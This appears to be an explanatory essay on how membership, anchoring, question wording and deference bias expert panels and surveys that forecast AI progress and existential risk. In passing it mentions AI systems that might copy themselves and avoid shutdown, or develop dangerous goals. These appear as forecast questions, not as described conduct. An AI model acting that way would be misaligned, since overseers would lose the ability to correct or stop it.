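Several participants blamed the format of the tournament. In a comment on the announcement, one recalled working with about a dozen mostly anonymous users and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls.

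### Which group was more accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
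| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four but worse on climate technology. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50. A simple explanation is that the experts expected technology in general to advance faster, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

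Neither group's individual forecasters did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. However, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. A correlation would have given some reason to trust either the more worried or the less worried forecasters about 2100. Without one, resolved questions offer little help in choosing the right mix of members.

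More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence about which group to believe.

### What sceptical and concerned forecasters disagreed about

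Some readers of the 2023 results thought the two sides hadn't engaged with each other for long enough. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The organisers picked 11 sceptics, who had given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100 in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. They also picked 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put that chance above 10 percent. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Because the organisers chose the groups to differ, the gap between them doesn't show the typical gap between superforecasters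 and AI experts.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on an online platform and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other side in which each had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years.

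| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median went up while their mean went down, so a headline could accurately have called them more worried or less worried. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the public and political response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

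The mean estimate for all 22 people fell from about 14.5 to 12.1 percent during the project. If only one in ten had come from the concerned camp, with everyone's final views unchanged, the mean would have been 2.8 percent. That change in the mix would have lowered the mean about four times as much as two months of debate did. The panel's estimate also depends on whether it is reported as a mean or a median. By the end, the highest sceptic was at 2 percent and the lowest concerned participant at 2.4 percent, so the median of the whole group was 2.2 percent, less than a fifth of the mean.

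Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against one of these, that the sides hadn't engaged with or didn't understand each other, because participants could summarise the opposing arguments well.

Different expectations about the near future didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

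The long run mattered much more. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The groups also gave fairly similar chances to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being (30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. So a good deal of the disagreement was about when things might go wrong. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

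The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview, and it seems the most important for anyone choosing a panel.

The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations of danger. When organisers decide how many of each to invite, they therefore also decide how much theoretical arguments will count towards the panel's estimate.

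### Who answered earlier surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence, attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the people invited, 170 (31 percent) responded.

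The table combines dates from AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* with figures on superintelligence from the website of PT-AI, the philosophy conference. "Human-level AI" meant a system that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

| Group | Median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that |
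| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI conferences | 2040 | 90% |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 2048 | 60% |
| Greek association | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 most cited authors | 2040 | 50% |
| All respondents | 2040 | 75% |

People who go to conferences on AGI presumably tend to think that it is possible and important. Their response rate was 65 percent, compared with 29 percent for the most cited authors and 10 percent for the Greek association, so they supplied over 40 percent of the responses despite receiving only about a fifth of the invitations. This hardly affected the estimated date, since the most cited authors gave the same one, but it had a large effect on the superintelligence estimate, where the overall median was well above the median of every group except theirs.

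The research group AI Impacts surveyed a more uniform population, authors who had recently published at leading AI venues. Its 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences. The 2023 survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents from six venues. The forecast date for a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second.

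Adding four venues could have caused a composition effect, but authors from the old and new venues had similar opinions. A change in the regional mix could also have moved the date, because respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected these machines 11 years earlier than the others did. But even if the sample had gone from including no such respondents to including only them, the date would have moved by about 11 years, less than the actual shift of 13. Most of the shift therefore probably came from researchers changing their minds, in a year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

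Other changes between the two surveys are harder to interpret. The average chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14 to 9 percent, but the median stayed about the same. A reader who saw only the median would have missed the change. Yet when the surveys asked directly about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the mean barely moved, from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. (The wording of questions also affected answers in these surveys, sometimes by decades.)

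Only 15 percent of the people contacted in 2023 took part. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), reports that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but organisers can't check whether the people who didn't answer held different opinions from those who did.

For example, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. If people with this view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share among those invited would be about 23 percent. With no assumptions about the 85 percent who did not respond, the true share could be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent. The extremes are very unlikely, but the survey's large size does not rule them out.

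The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed a more academic group for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, and about a fifth worked in corporate research. Around 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The academic majority probably doesn't explain that result by itself. If 85 percent of the academics and 58 percent of the others held this view, the total would match the reported one. At those same rates, the total would still be 67 percent if academics made up only a third of the panel. The result also doesn't contradict the AI Impacts surveys, because someone can expect AGI by 2047 and also think that it will take new methods.

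AI has reached some milestones sooner than older forecasts predicted. In 2023, respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem less than three years later, as Quanta Magazine reported, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams described followed in November 2026.

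A different mix of members wouldn't always have made a panel's estimate more accurate. In the persuasion tournament, the median expert expected AI to win gold at the mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. The median of a combined group always lies between the medians of its parts, so no mix of those two groups would have had a median forecast of 2025, the year it happened.

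### Three statistical checks

Organisers can correct for uneven response rates by reweighting the answers to match the people they invited. Each respondent gets a weight:

weight = group's share of the people invited ÷ group's share of the respondents

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people at the AGI conferences received a fifth of the invitations but gave two fifths of the answers. Weighting each group by its share of the invitations would make each of their answers count about half as much.

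Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that the organisers know, such as employer or region. If worried researchers are more likely to respond in every region, reweighting by region leaves that bias in place. Reweighting also makes the result noisier. If a survey invites equal numbers of academics and company staff, but 90 academics and 10 company staff respond, each company employee gets nine times the weight of an academic. The reweighted average is then only about as precise as an unweighted average of 36 people.

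Another check is to report each group separately, as the tournament did. Readers can then calculate the panel mean using whatever shares they think are right. But some groups are very small. Bridget Williams and the institute report that the biological experts gave pathogens a 1.01 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 0.012 percent for the superforecasters. The experts' estimate is more than 80 times as high, but it comes from just seven people, and replacing one or two of them might change it a lot.

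Organisers can also recompute the result with one group left out, and repeat this for each group. If a group has share *w* and mean *m*, the mean of everyone else is

(panel mean − *w* × *m*) ÷ (1 − *w*)

The organisers need the individual answers to recalculate a median for a different mix of members, but the group medians are sometimes enough to set limits on it. Without the AGI conference group, the median chance of superintelligence in Müller and Bostrom's survey would fall from 75 percent to between 50 and 60 percent, because the other three groups' medians are all in that range. In the tournament, the natural test is to drop the experts who had attended effective altruism meetups.

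If leaving out a group changes a panel's estimate a lot, the estimate depends on that group, but the group isn't necessarily wrong. For example, if only one team on a computer security panel had tested the system, its answers might well be both the most extreme and the most accurate.

None of these checks can correct for surveying the wrong population, because a group that nobody invited has no average to reweight, report or leave out. Even with perfect response rates, AI Impacts would learn only what authors at six AI venues think. The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed partly about how hard it would be to kill every human and how society would respond to danger, and publishing machine learning papers does little to prepare someone to answer either question.

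It isn't obvious who should be on the list instead. Bridget Williams and the institute said they didn't know what a representative population of biosecurity experts would look like. For AI risk, organisers can look for people who have studied the subject, as the tournament did, but many of them studied it because they were already worried. Organisers can also survey AI researchers in general, many of whom have barely considered the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. The first explanation favours a panel of specialists and the second a broader one, but the survey's results are consistent with both.

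## Anchoring on numbers, examples and question wording

A panel's estimate can also change while its membership stays the same, because people's answers depend partly on the numbers, examples and answer formats they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In the classic experiment, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune land on a number, then asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 percent when it landed on 65. The 55-point difference on the wheel moved the median answer by 20 points, or 36 percent of the difference.

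The wheel carried no information about Africa, so any influence it had was a mistake. The numbers that AI panels see often do carry information, and then people should move towards them. Suppose a security expert thinks that a certain attack has a 45 percent chance of success, with a standard deviation of 20 points. She then learns that a team of forecasters put it at 25 percent, with a standard deviation of 10. If the two errors are independent, the weight she should give to the forecasters' number is

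her variance ÷ (her variance + their variance)

The 25 percent figure gets a weight of 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8, so she should move from 45 percent to 29 percent. If the 25 had come from spinning a wheel, she should have stayed at 45. An observer who sees only that she moved to 29 cannot tell whether she learned something or was anchored. Researchers can test for anchoring by giving people random numbers, as Tversky and Kahneman did.

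Anchoring has held up well since then. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after correcting for publication bias. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person shown a high number would give a higher answer than one shown a low number about 72 percent of the time. The effect was weak or absent when people happened to see a number but didn't have to compare it with anything.

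*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 participants, found that incentives had little or no effect on anchoring. LEAP's prizes for accuracy may therefore discourage deliberate exaggeration without protecting panelists against anchoring. In the experiment, anchoring was stronger when the anchors were more extreme and weaker when they were less informative.

### Wording effects in the AI Impacts surveys

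The AI Impacts surveys asked for timelines in two ways. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the number of years until a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, respondents who gave years put a 50 percent chance at 17 years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 34 years.

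Respondents got a version at random, so differences in who answered can't explain the gap. The gap is also larger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between 2022 and 2023. An organiser who used only one version would have reported either 2040 or 2057. Grace and colleagues didn't know which version was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight and got 2047.

Anchoring could explain some of the gap, since a question that mentions "50 years" may make a distant date seem more normal. But the two versions also require different calculations. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers. If someone gives less than a 50 percent chance at 50 years, their date for a 50 percent chance comes from extending the curve past their answers.

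The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task. The two dates were decades apart in all three surveys, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or close to it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 figure for occupations, which put full automation 122 years away.

| Survey | 50% chance of AI doing all tasks | 50% chance of AI doing all occupations | Gap |
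| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. The examples may have influenced them. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. Another possible explanation is that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated when companies would replace workers, although the question was about when this would be feasible. Asking about tasks straight after the same four jobs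 would help to separate these explanations.

Wording had a smaller effect on the questions about extinction. Respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent to "future AI advances" causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. For "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, the median was 10 percent and the mean 19.4 percent. The second question should have had the lower answer, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. The 3.2-point gap in the means is unlikely to be chance with samples of 1,321 and 661, and the 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. Perhaps respondents gave the second question higher answers because a specific story makes a disaster easier to imagine.

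Some changes to questions had little effect on the answers. Half the people who answered a question about AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. They wanted society to give the subject about the same priority as the other half did.

### Reference events and very small probabilities

The largest effect so far comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its persuasion tournament. The survey asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent from AI, both between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts.

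The institute then asked the same group again, but gave them about ten reference events with known odds. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, people had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These medians are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the original ones.

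The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show how much each contributed. The original answers may also have been anchored, because people who think in whole percentages can't go below 1 percent without saying zero. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number.

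Those people may have been trying to say "extremely unlikely" in whatever units the list offered. If so, their answers show how they rank extinction against other events, but not how likely they think it is. Karger gave another example of how loosely people's words can match their numbers: Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI causing human extinction, and put the chance at about 15 percent.

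Reference events can also make estimates more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of around 1 in 50,000. She had used the lightning figure as evidence, reasoning that stings probably kill more people. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against a known answer, and lightning deaths provide very little information about AI.

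Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, noted that people often treat very small probabilities as zero until asked about them, and then overestimate them. They planned to test top forecasters on rare events in simulated worlds, where the right answer is known. By September 2024, early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate estimates of low probabilities.

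The institute had not yet tried the reference events on superforecasters or experts. Their estimates would probably change much less than the public's, since superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and many experts had a number in mind beforehand. But even a much smaller effect, such as a 100-fold drop in both groups' estimates, would lower the experts' median for extinction from AI from 3 percent to 0.03 percent. The experts' median would still be about eight times the superforecasters'. So the tournament may be better evidence about how the two groups compare than about how large the risk is.

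### Baselines in AI risk elicitations

Organisers of structured elicitations often deliberately give experts a number. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help criminals to create and deploy malware in an attack on a large company. They told the experts that the criminals would have a 25 percent chance of success at this step without a model, a baseline that professional forecasters had produced in another study.

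The experts also saw five hacking tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests for AI. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest task and 5.5 hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts had to assume it was the hardest one the model could solve, and then estimate the criminals' chance of success. They had 7.5 minutes to read about the task and give a first estimate, 5 minutes to look at each other's answers and discuss them, and 2.5 minutes to revise.

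The experts estimated a 30 to 35 percent chance of success with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. These figures come from few people. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the task.

Every expert started from a baseline of 25 percent, so the study can't show how much that number influenced the results. If the baseline had been 10 percent, experts who think of a model as adding 5 to 10 percentage points would have answered 15 to 20 percent. Experts who think of it as multiplying the chance of success by 1.2 to 1.4 would have answered 12 to 14 percent. Experts who had their own view of how often criminals succeed with a model's help would still have answered 30 to 35 percent, and the model would have appeared to triple the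 criminals' chances. Giving a random half of the experts a different baseline would have shown which of these is closest to the truth.

The order of the tasks may also have acted as an anchor. The experts knew the tasks were getting harder, and each had just given an estimate for an easier one, so a higher number was the natural next answer. A higher number was probably also correct, because a more capable model should help criminals more. The order therefore gives little reason to doubt that the estimates should rise, but it makes the size of each increase less certain.

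Later work applied the same approach to more parts of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts for a best guess and a range, and lets them decide how confident they are in the range. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it wouldn't correct for an anchor that shifts the guess and both ends of the range together.

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), reports how the experts used the baselines and tasks in a model of ransomware attacks. One expert gave a number that was a third of the baseline and seems to have ignored it. Another gave the same estimate for every task. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. That could be because probabilities can't go above 100 percent. If the baseline is 60 percent and everyone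 thinks AI helps attackers, all the answers must be between 60 and 100 percent. Close agreement on such a question isn't strong evidence that the experts would have agreed without the baseline.

The experts' estimates also differed by benchmark, rising more steeply between the easiest and hardest tasks of BountyBench, another cybersecurity test, than between those of Cybench. This may not be anchoring, because the two tests measure different skills and the experts used them to estimate different parts of the attack.

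### Whether anchoring depends on who is on the panel

Anchoring isn't a composition effect in itself, but it depends on membership if some people are more easily anchored than others. A simple model of one person's answer is

answer = (1 − *k*) × own view + *k* × anchor

Here *k* measures how strongly the anchor influences a person's estimate, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who repeats it. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, *k* was about 0.36. If the organisers raise the anchor by 20 points, the panel's mean rises by 20 times the average *k*. For example, the mean would rise by 10 points for a panel of novices with an average *k* of 0.5, and by 4 points for a panel of experts with an average *k* of 0.2.

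In this model, a shared anchor can also hide a composition effect. Suppose two groups' own views average 20 and 40 percent. If *k* is 0.36 for everyone, their average answers would be about 13 points apart instead of 20. Because the anchor makes the groups look more alike, an organiser might wrongly conclude that it hardly matters which one to invite.

Studies disagree about whether expertise protects people from anchoring. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* describes two experiments in which researchers trained some participants in a visual estimation task before showing them anchors. The trained participants were less anchored than the novices. This is good evidence that expertise itself can help, because the researchers created the difference in expertise. Some earlier studies also found that experts were less anchored than novices, but others found them equally or more anchored.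 In 1987, for example, Northcraft and Neale found that comparison prices influenced experienced estate agents' house valuations as much as students'.

AI researchers may get less protection than the trained participants did. People can learn to judge what they see by practising on examples with known answers, but there are no such examples for human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, which makes it hard to calibrate their forecasts. Someone who knows a great deal about AI models can still be unsure whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

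Having a settled view probably matters more than technical expertise. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, and suggested that further examples of unlikely events wouldn't make these people's answers radically lower. If so, reference events would mostly affect everyone else. In a hypothetical panel of 100 people, 20 have long believed that the risk is 20 percent. The other 80 say 5 percent on a percentage scale but one in a million after seeing reference events. The reference events would cut the panel's mean from 8 to 4 percent and its median from 5 percent to one in a million. The mean would then depend almost entirely on how many people who held the 20 percent view the organisers had invited.

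Surveys often change the answer format and the respondents at the same time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction for the audience of an event at Harvard. Attendees chose a probability range instead of writing a number, and their median answer before the event was the 40 to 60 percent range. AI researchers answering the original question had given a median of 5 percent. People who attend an event on existential risk are presumably more worried than most, but the question was also worded slightly differently, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the audience from that of the answer format.

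Anchoring could also reflect the views of the organisers, who are not on the panel but choose what its members see. Organisers who all worry about AI might mention a well-known scientist's estimate of 10 percent as background, while sceptical ones might list the odds of winning a lottery. Either group could bias the ratings without intending to. Inviting more people wouldn't reduce this bias, since everyone would see the same number.

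There is no sign that the organisers of these studies chose numbers to suit their own views. AI Impacts used both versions of its timeline question, and Murray and colleagues took their baseline from outside forecasters. Even so, those forecasters' opinion may have influenced every answer the cybersecurity experts gave, even if none of the forecasters was on the panel.

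## Deference to other experts

The cybersecurity experts in Murray and colleagues' study may have stayed close to the 25 percent baseline because they could see the number. They may also have deferred to the professional forecasters who produced it. Deference means adopting another person's judgment, wholly or partly, because of who they are or what they seem to know. Someone who changes their mind after checking an argument has instead been persuaded, since the same argument would have convinced them coming from a stranger.

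Panel members defer to status when they adopt someone's view because that person is senior or famous. They defer to a shared source when several of them take their view from the same report or forecaster, often without realising that their colleagues did too. They defer to private information when they think someone has seen something they haven't, such as an unreleased model.

Deference to people with private information is often the easiest kind to justify and the hardest to check. In a comment under a 2022 forum post on AI timelines, one reader recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach some milestone. Asked why, they said smart people they trusted had told them. The reader traced the belief through those people to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the prediction came true about a year later. The dozen were right to listen, but because their belief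 came from one person, their agreement counted as only one piece of evidence. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic also have to take some private evidence on trust.

### Why sensible deference can make a panel worse

Suppose nine people estimate how many months it will take AI to pass some test. Eight of them have a typical error of 10 months. The ninth works on such tests and has a typical error of 6. If their errors are independent, the average of all nine answers has a typical error of about 3.2 months, because guesses that are too high partly cancel guesses that are too low.

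If the eight adopt the ninth's answer because they know she is more accurate, each sensibly cuts their typical error from 10 months to 6. But the panel's average is then just her answer, so its typical error nearly doubles, to 6 months. Even if the eight blend her answer with their own to make each of them as accurate as possible, the panel's typical error rises to 4.7 months. Copying her would help the panel only if her typical error were below about 3.2 months, or a third of everyone else's.

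A standard formula shows how much a panel loses when its members' errors are correlated:

effective number of independent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A panel of *n* members is worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people, where *r* is the average correlation between two members' errors. The value of *r* is 0 if one member's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone is wrong in the same direction by the same amount. The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate. With 40 members and *r* = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 39 × 0.3, or 12.7, so the panel is worth 40 / 12.7, or about three independent people.

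| Members | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 400 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1 / *r*, however many people join. At *r* = 0.3, expanding the panel from 40 members to 400 barely raises it, while halving the correlation to 0.15 would raise it to nearly six with the original 40. Correlation also weakens the case for replacing a few insiders with a large group of outsiders. If 25 outsiders' estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points and no shared bias, their average has a typical error of 3.0 points when their errors are independent, but 8.6 points when *r* is 0.3.

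Nobody can measure *r* for a question like human extinction, because that would require knowing the errors, but resolved questions give a hint. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on all four AI questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their errors about AI were probably far from independent. Deference is only one possible reason, since people can also make the same mistake separately, for example by extending the same slow trend.

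### When seeing other people's answers helps

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people in a crowd see each other's answers in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered each question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for answers close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

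When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and sometimes outside it. An official who consulted such a group could easily mistake its close agreement and high confidence for accuracy.

In 2017, Becker, Brackbill and Centola published a larger experiment with a more encouraging result. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate things like the number of calories in a plate of food. Most participants were in networks of 40, where they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise their own answer twice. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

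In the equal networks, the spread of answers shrank by 43 percent, but accuracy improved. The average individual's error fell by 23 percent, the group median's by 12 percent and the group mean's by 10 percent. Control groups who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's showed no significant improvement in the mean or median. Accuracy seems to have improved in the networks because people with good first answers tended to keep them, while people who were far off changed theirs more.

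In the unequal networks, the change in the group's accuracy depended on the central person's first answer. The error of the group's mean fell by 43 percent when that answer pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away. A dominant member of a panel could likewise make the panel's mean rating less accurate.

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that seeing other people's answers makes a group less diverse, and a simple identity shows why that need not do any harm:

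squared error of the group's mean = average squared error of its members − variance of their answers

For example, suppose the truth is 100 and two people answer 60 and 120. Their mean is 90. If they move to 80 and 100, the mean is still 90, but each is now closer to the truth. In the same way, if the Zurich students' answers became less diverse while their collective error stayed about the same, the students must have become more accurate individually. A later reanalysis of the data confirmed that they had.

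Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their groups' collective error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. Becker's team argued that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the kind of gain their own had found. But some of the slight improvement in Zurich came from the choice of questions. Most students guessed too low and a few guessed wildly high, so the average first guess for the number of murders was 838, while the median was 170 and the true number was 198. Seeing the inflated average pulled students' low guesses up towards the truth. On a question that most people overestimate, an inflated average would have made their guesses worse.

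Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to explain the conflicting results. They found that whether social influence improves a group's estimates depends on how concentrated the influence is and how people's first answers are spread. Concentrated influence tends to help when the first answers include a long tail of extreme guesses, because a few such guesses can badly distort a simple average and a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one. Equal influence is better when the answers have no such tail.

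Organisers of an AI panel can limit the effect of wild guesses by reporting the median forecast instead of the mean, without giving anyone extra influence. The long tail in forecasts of when AI milestones will arrive, where some people give dates centuries away, is therefore a weak argument for letting one expert lead the panel.

Most committees talk rather than exchange numerical estimates. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) found that informal discussion works much like a network with one person at the center, so whether it helps depends on what the members believed beforehand. Talkative or persuasive people presumably take the central place. The simulations in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* suggest that averaging members' separate answers works better than discussion when members are about equally skilled, but that discussion works better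 in the long run when some are much more skilled than others, because the group learns whom to follow.

Experts need feedback to learn which of their colleagues to defer to. People answering trivia questions together can find out who keeps getting them right. A panel that estimates the chance of losing control of AI has no such feedback, so its members may follow whoever has the best reputation, which could be a poor guide.

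### Scientific reviewers who see other scores

Students and online volunteers may defer more readily than experts do. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested whether experts defer to one another, using 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools who were reviewing 47 research proposals. Working online and anonymously, each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. Most then saw a range of invented scores, presented as coming from other reviewers, that was always entirely above or entirely below their own. The researchers based the real awards on the original scores to avoid harming applicants.

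Reviewers changed their score in 47 percent of these cases, usually by one point, and in all but one case they moved towards the invented scores. In a control group of 30 reviews, where reviewers could revise but saw no other scores, nobody changed their score. So experts do sometimes defer to anonymous colleagues. Some of the reviewers who kept their score may also have been slightly swayed, since the scale allowed only whole numbers.

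Some reviewers were much harder to move than others:

- The most highly cited tenth were about 24 percentage points less likely to revise than less cited reviewers.
- Women were about 13 points more likely to revise than men. The gap was wider in subfields with few women, and it disappeared where about 60 percent of reviewers were women.
- Reviewers who had given a very low score raised it only 24 percent of the time, while those who had given a very high score lowered it 64 percent of the time.

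It made no difference whether the invented scores came from reviewers in the same discipline or a different one.

Highly cited reviewers might have good reason not to defer to other reviewers if they were better judges. But their scores were hardly any closer to the average of the other reviewers' scores than anyone else's. This isn't a very good test of judgment, because a reviewer who spots a flaw that everyone else missed will also be far from the average.

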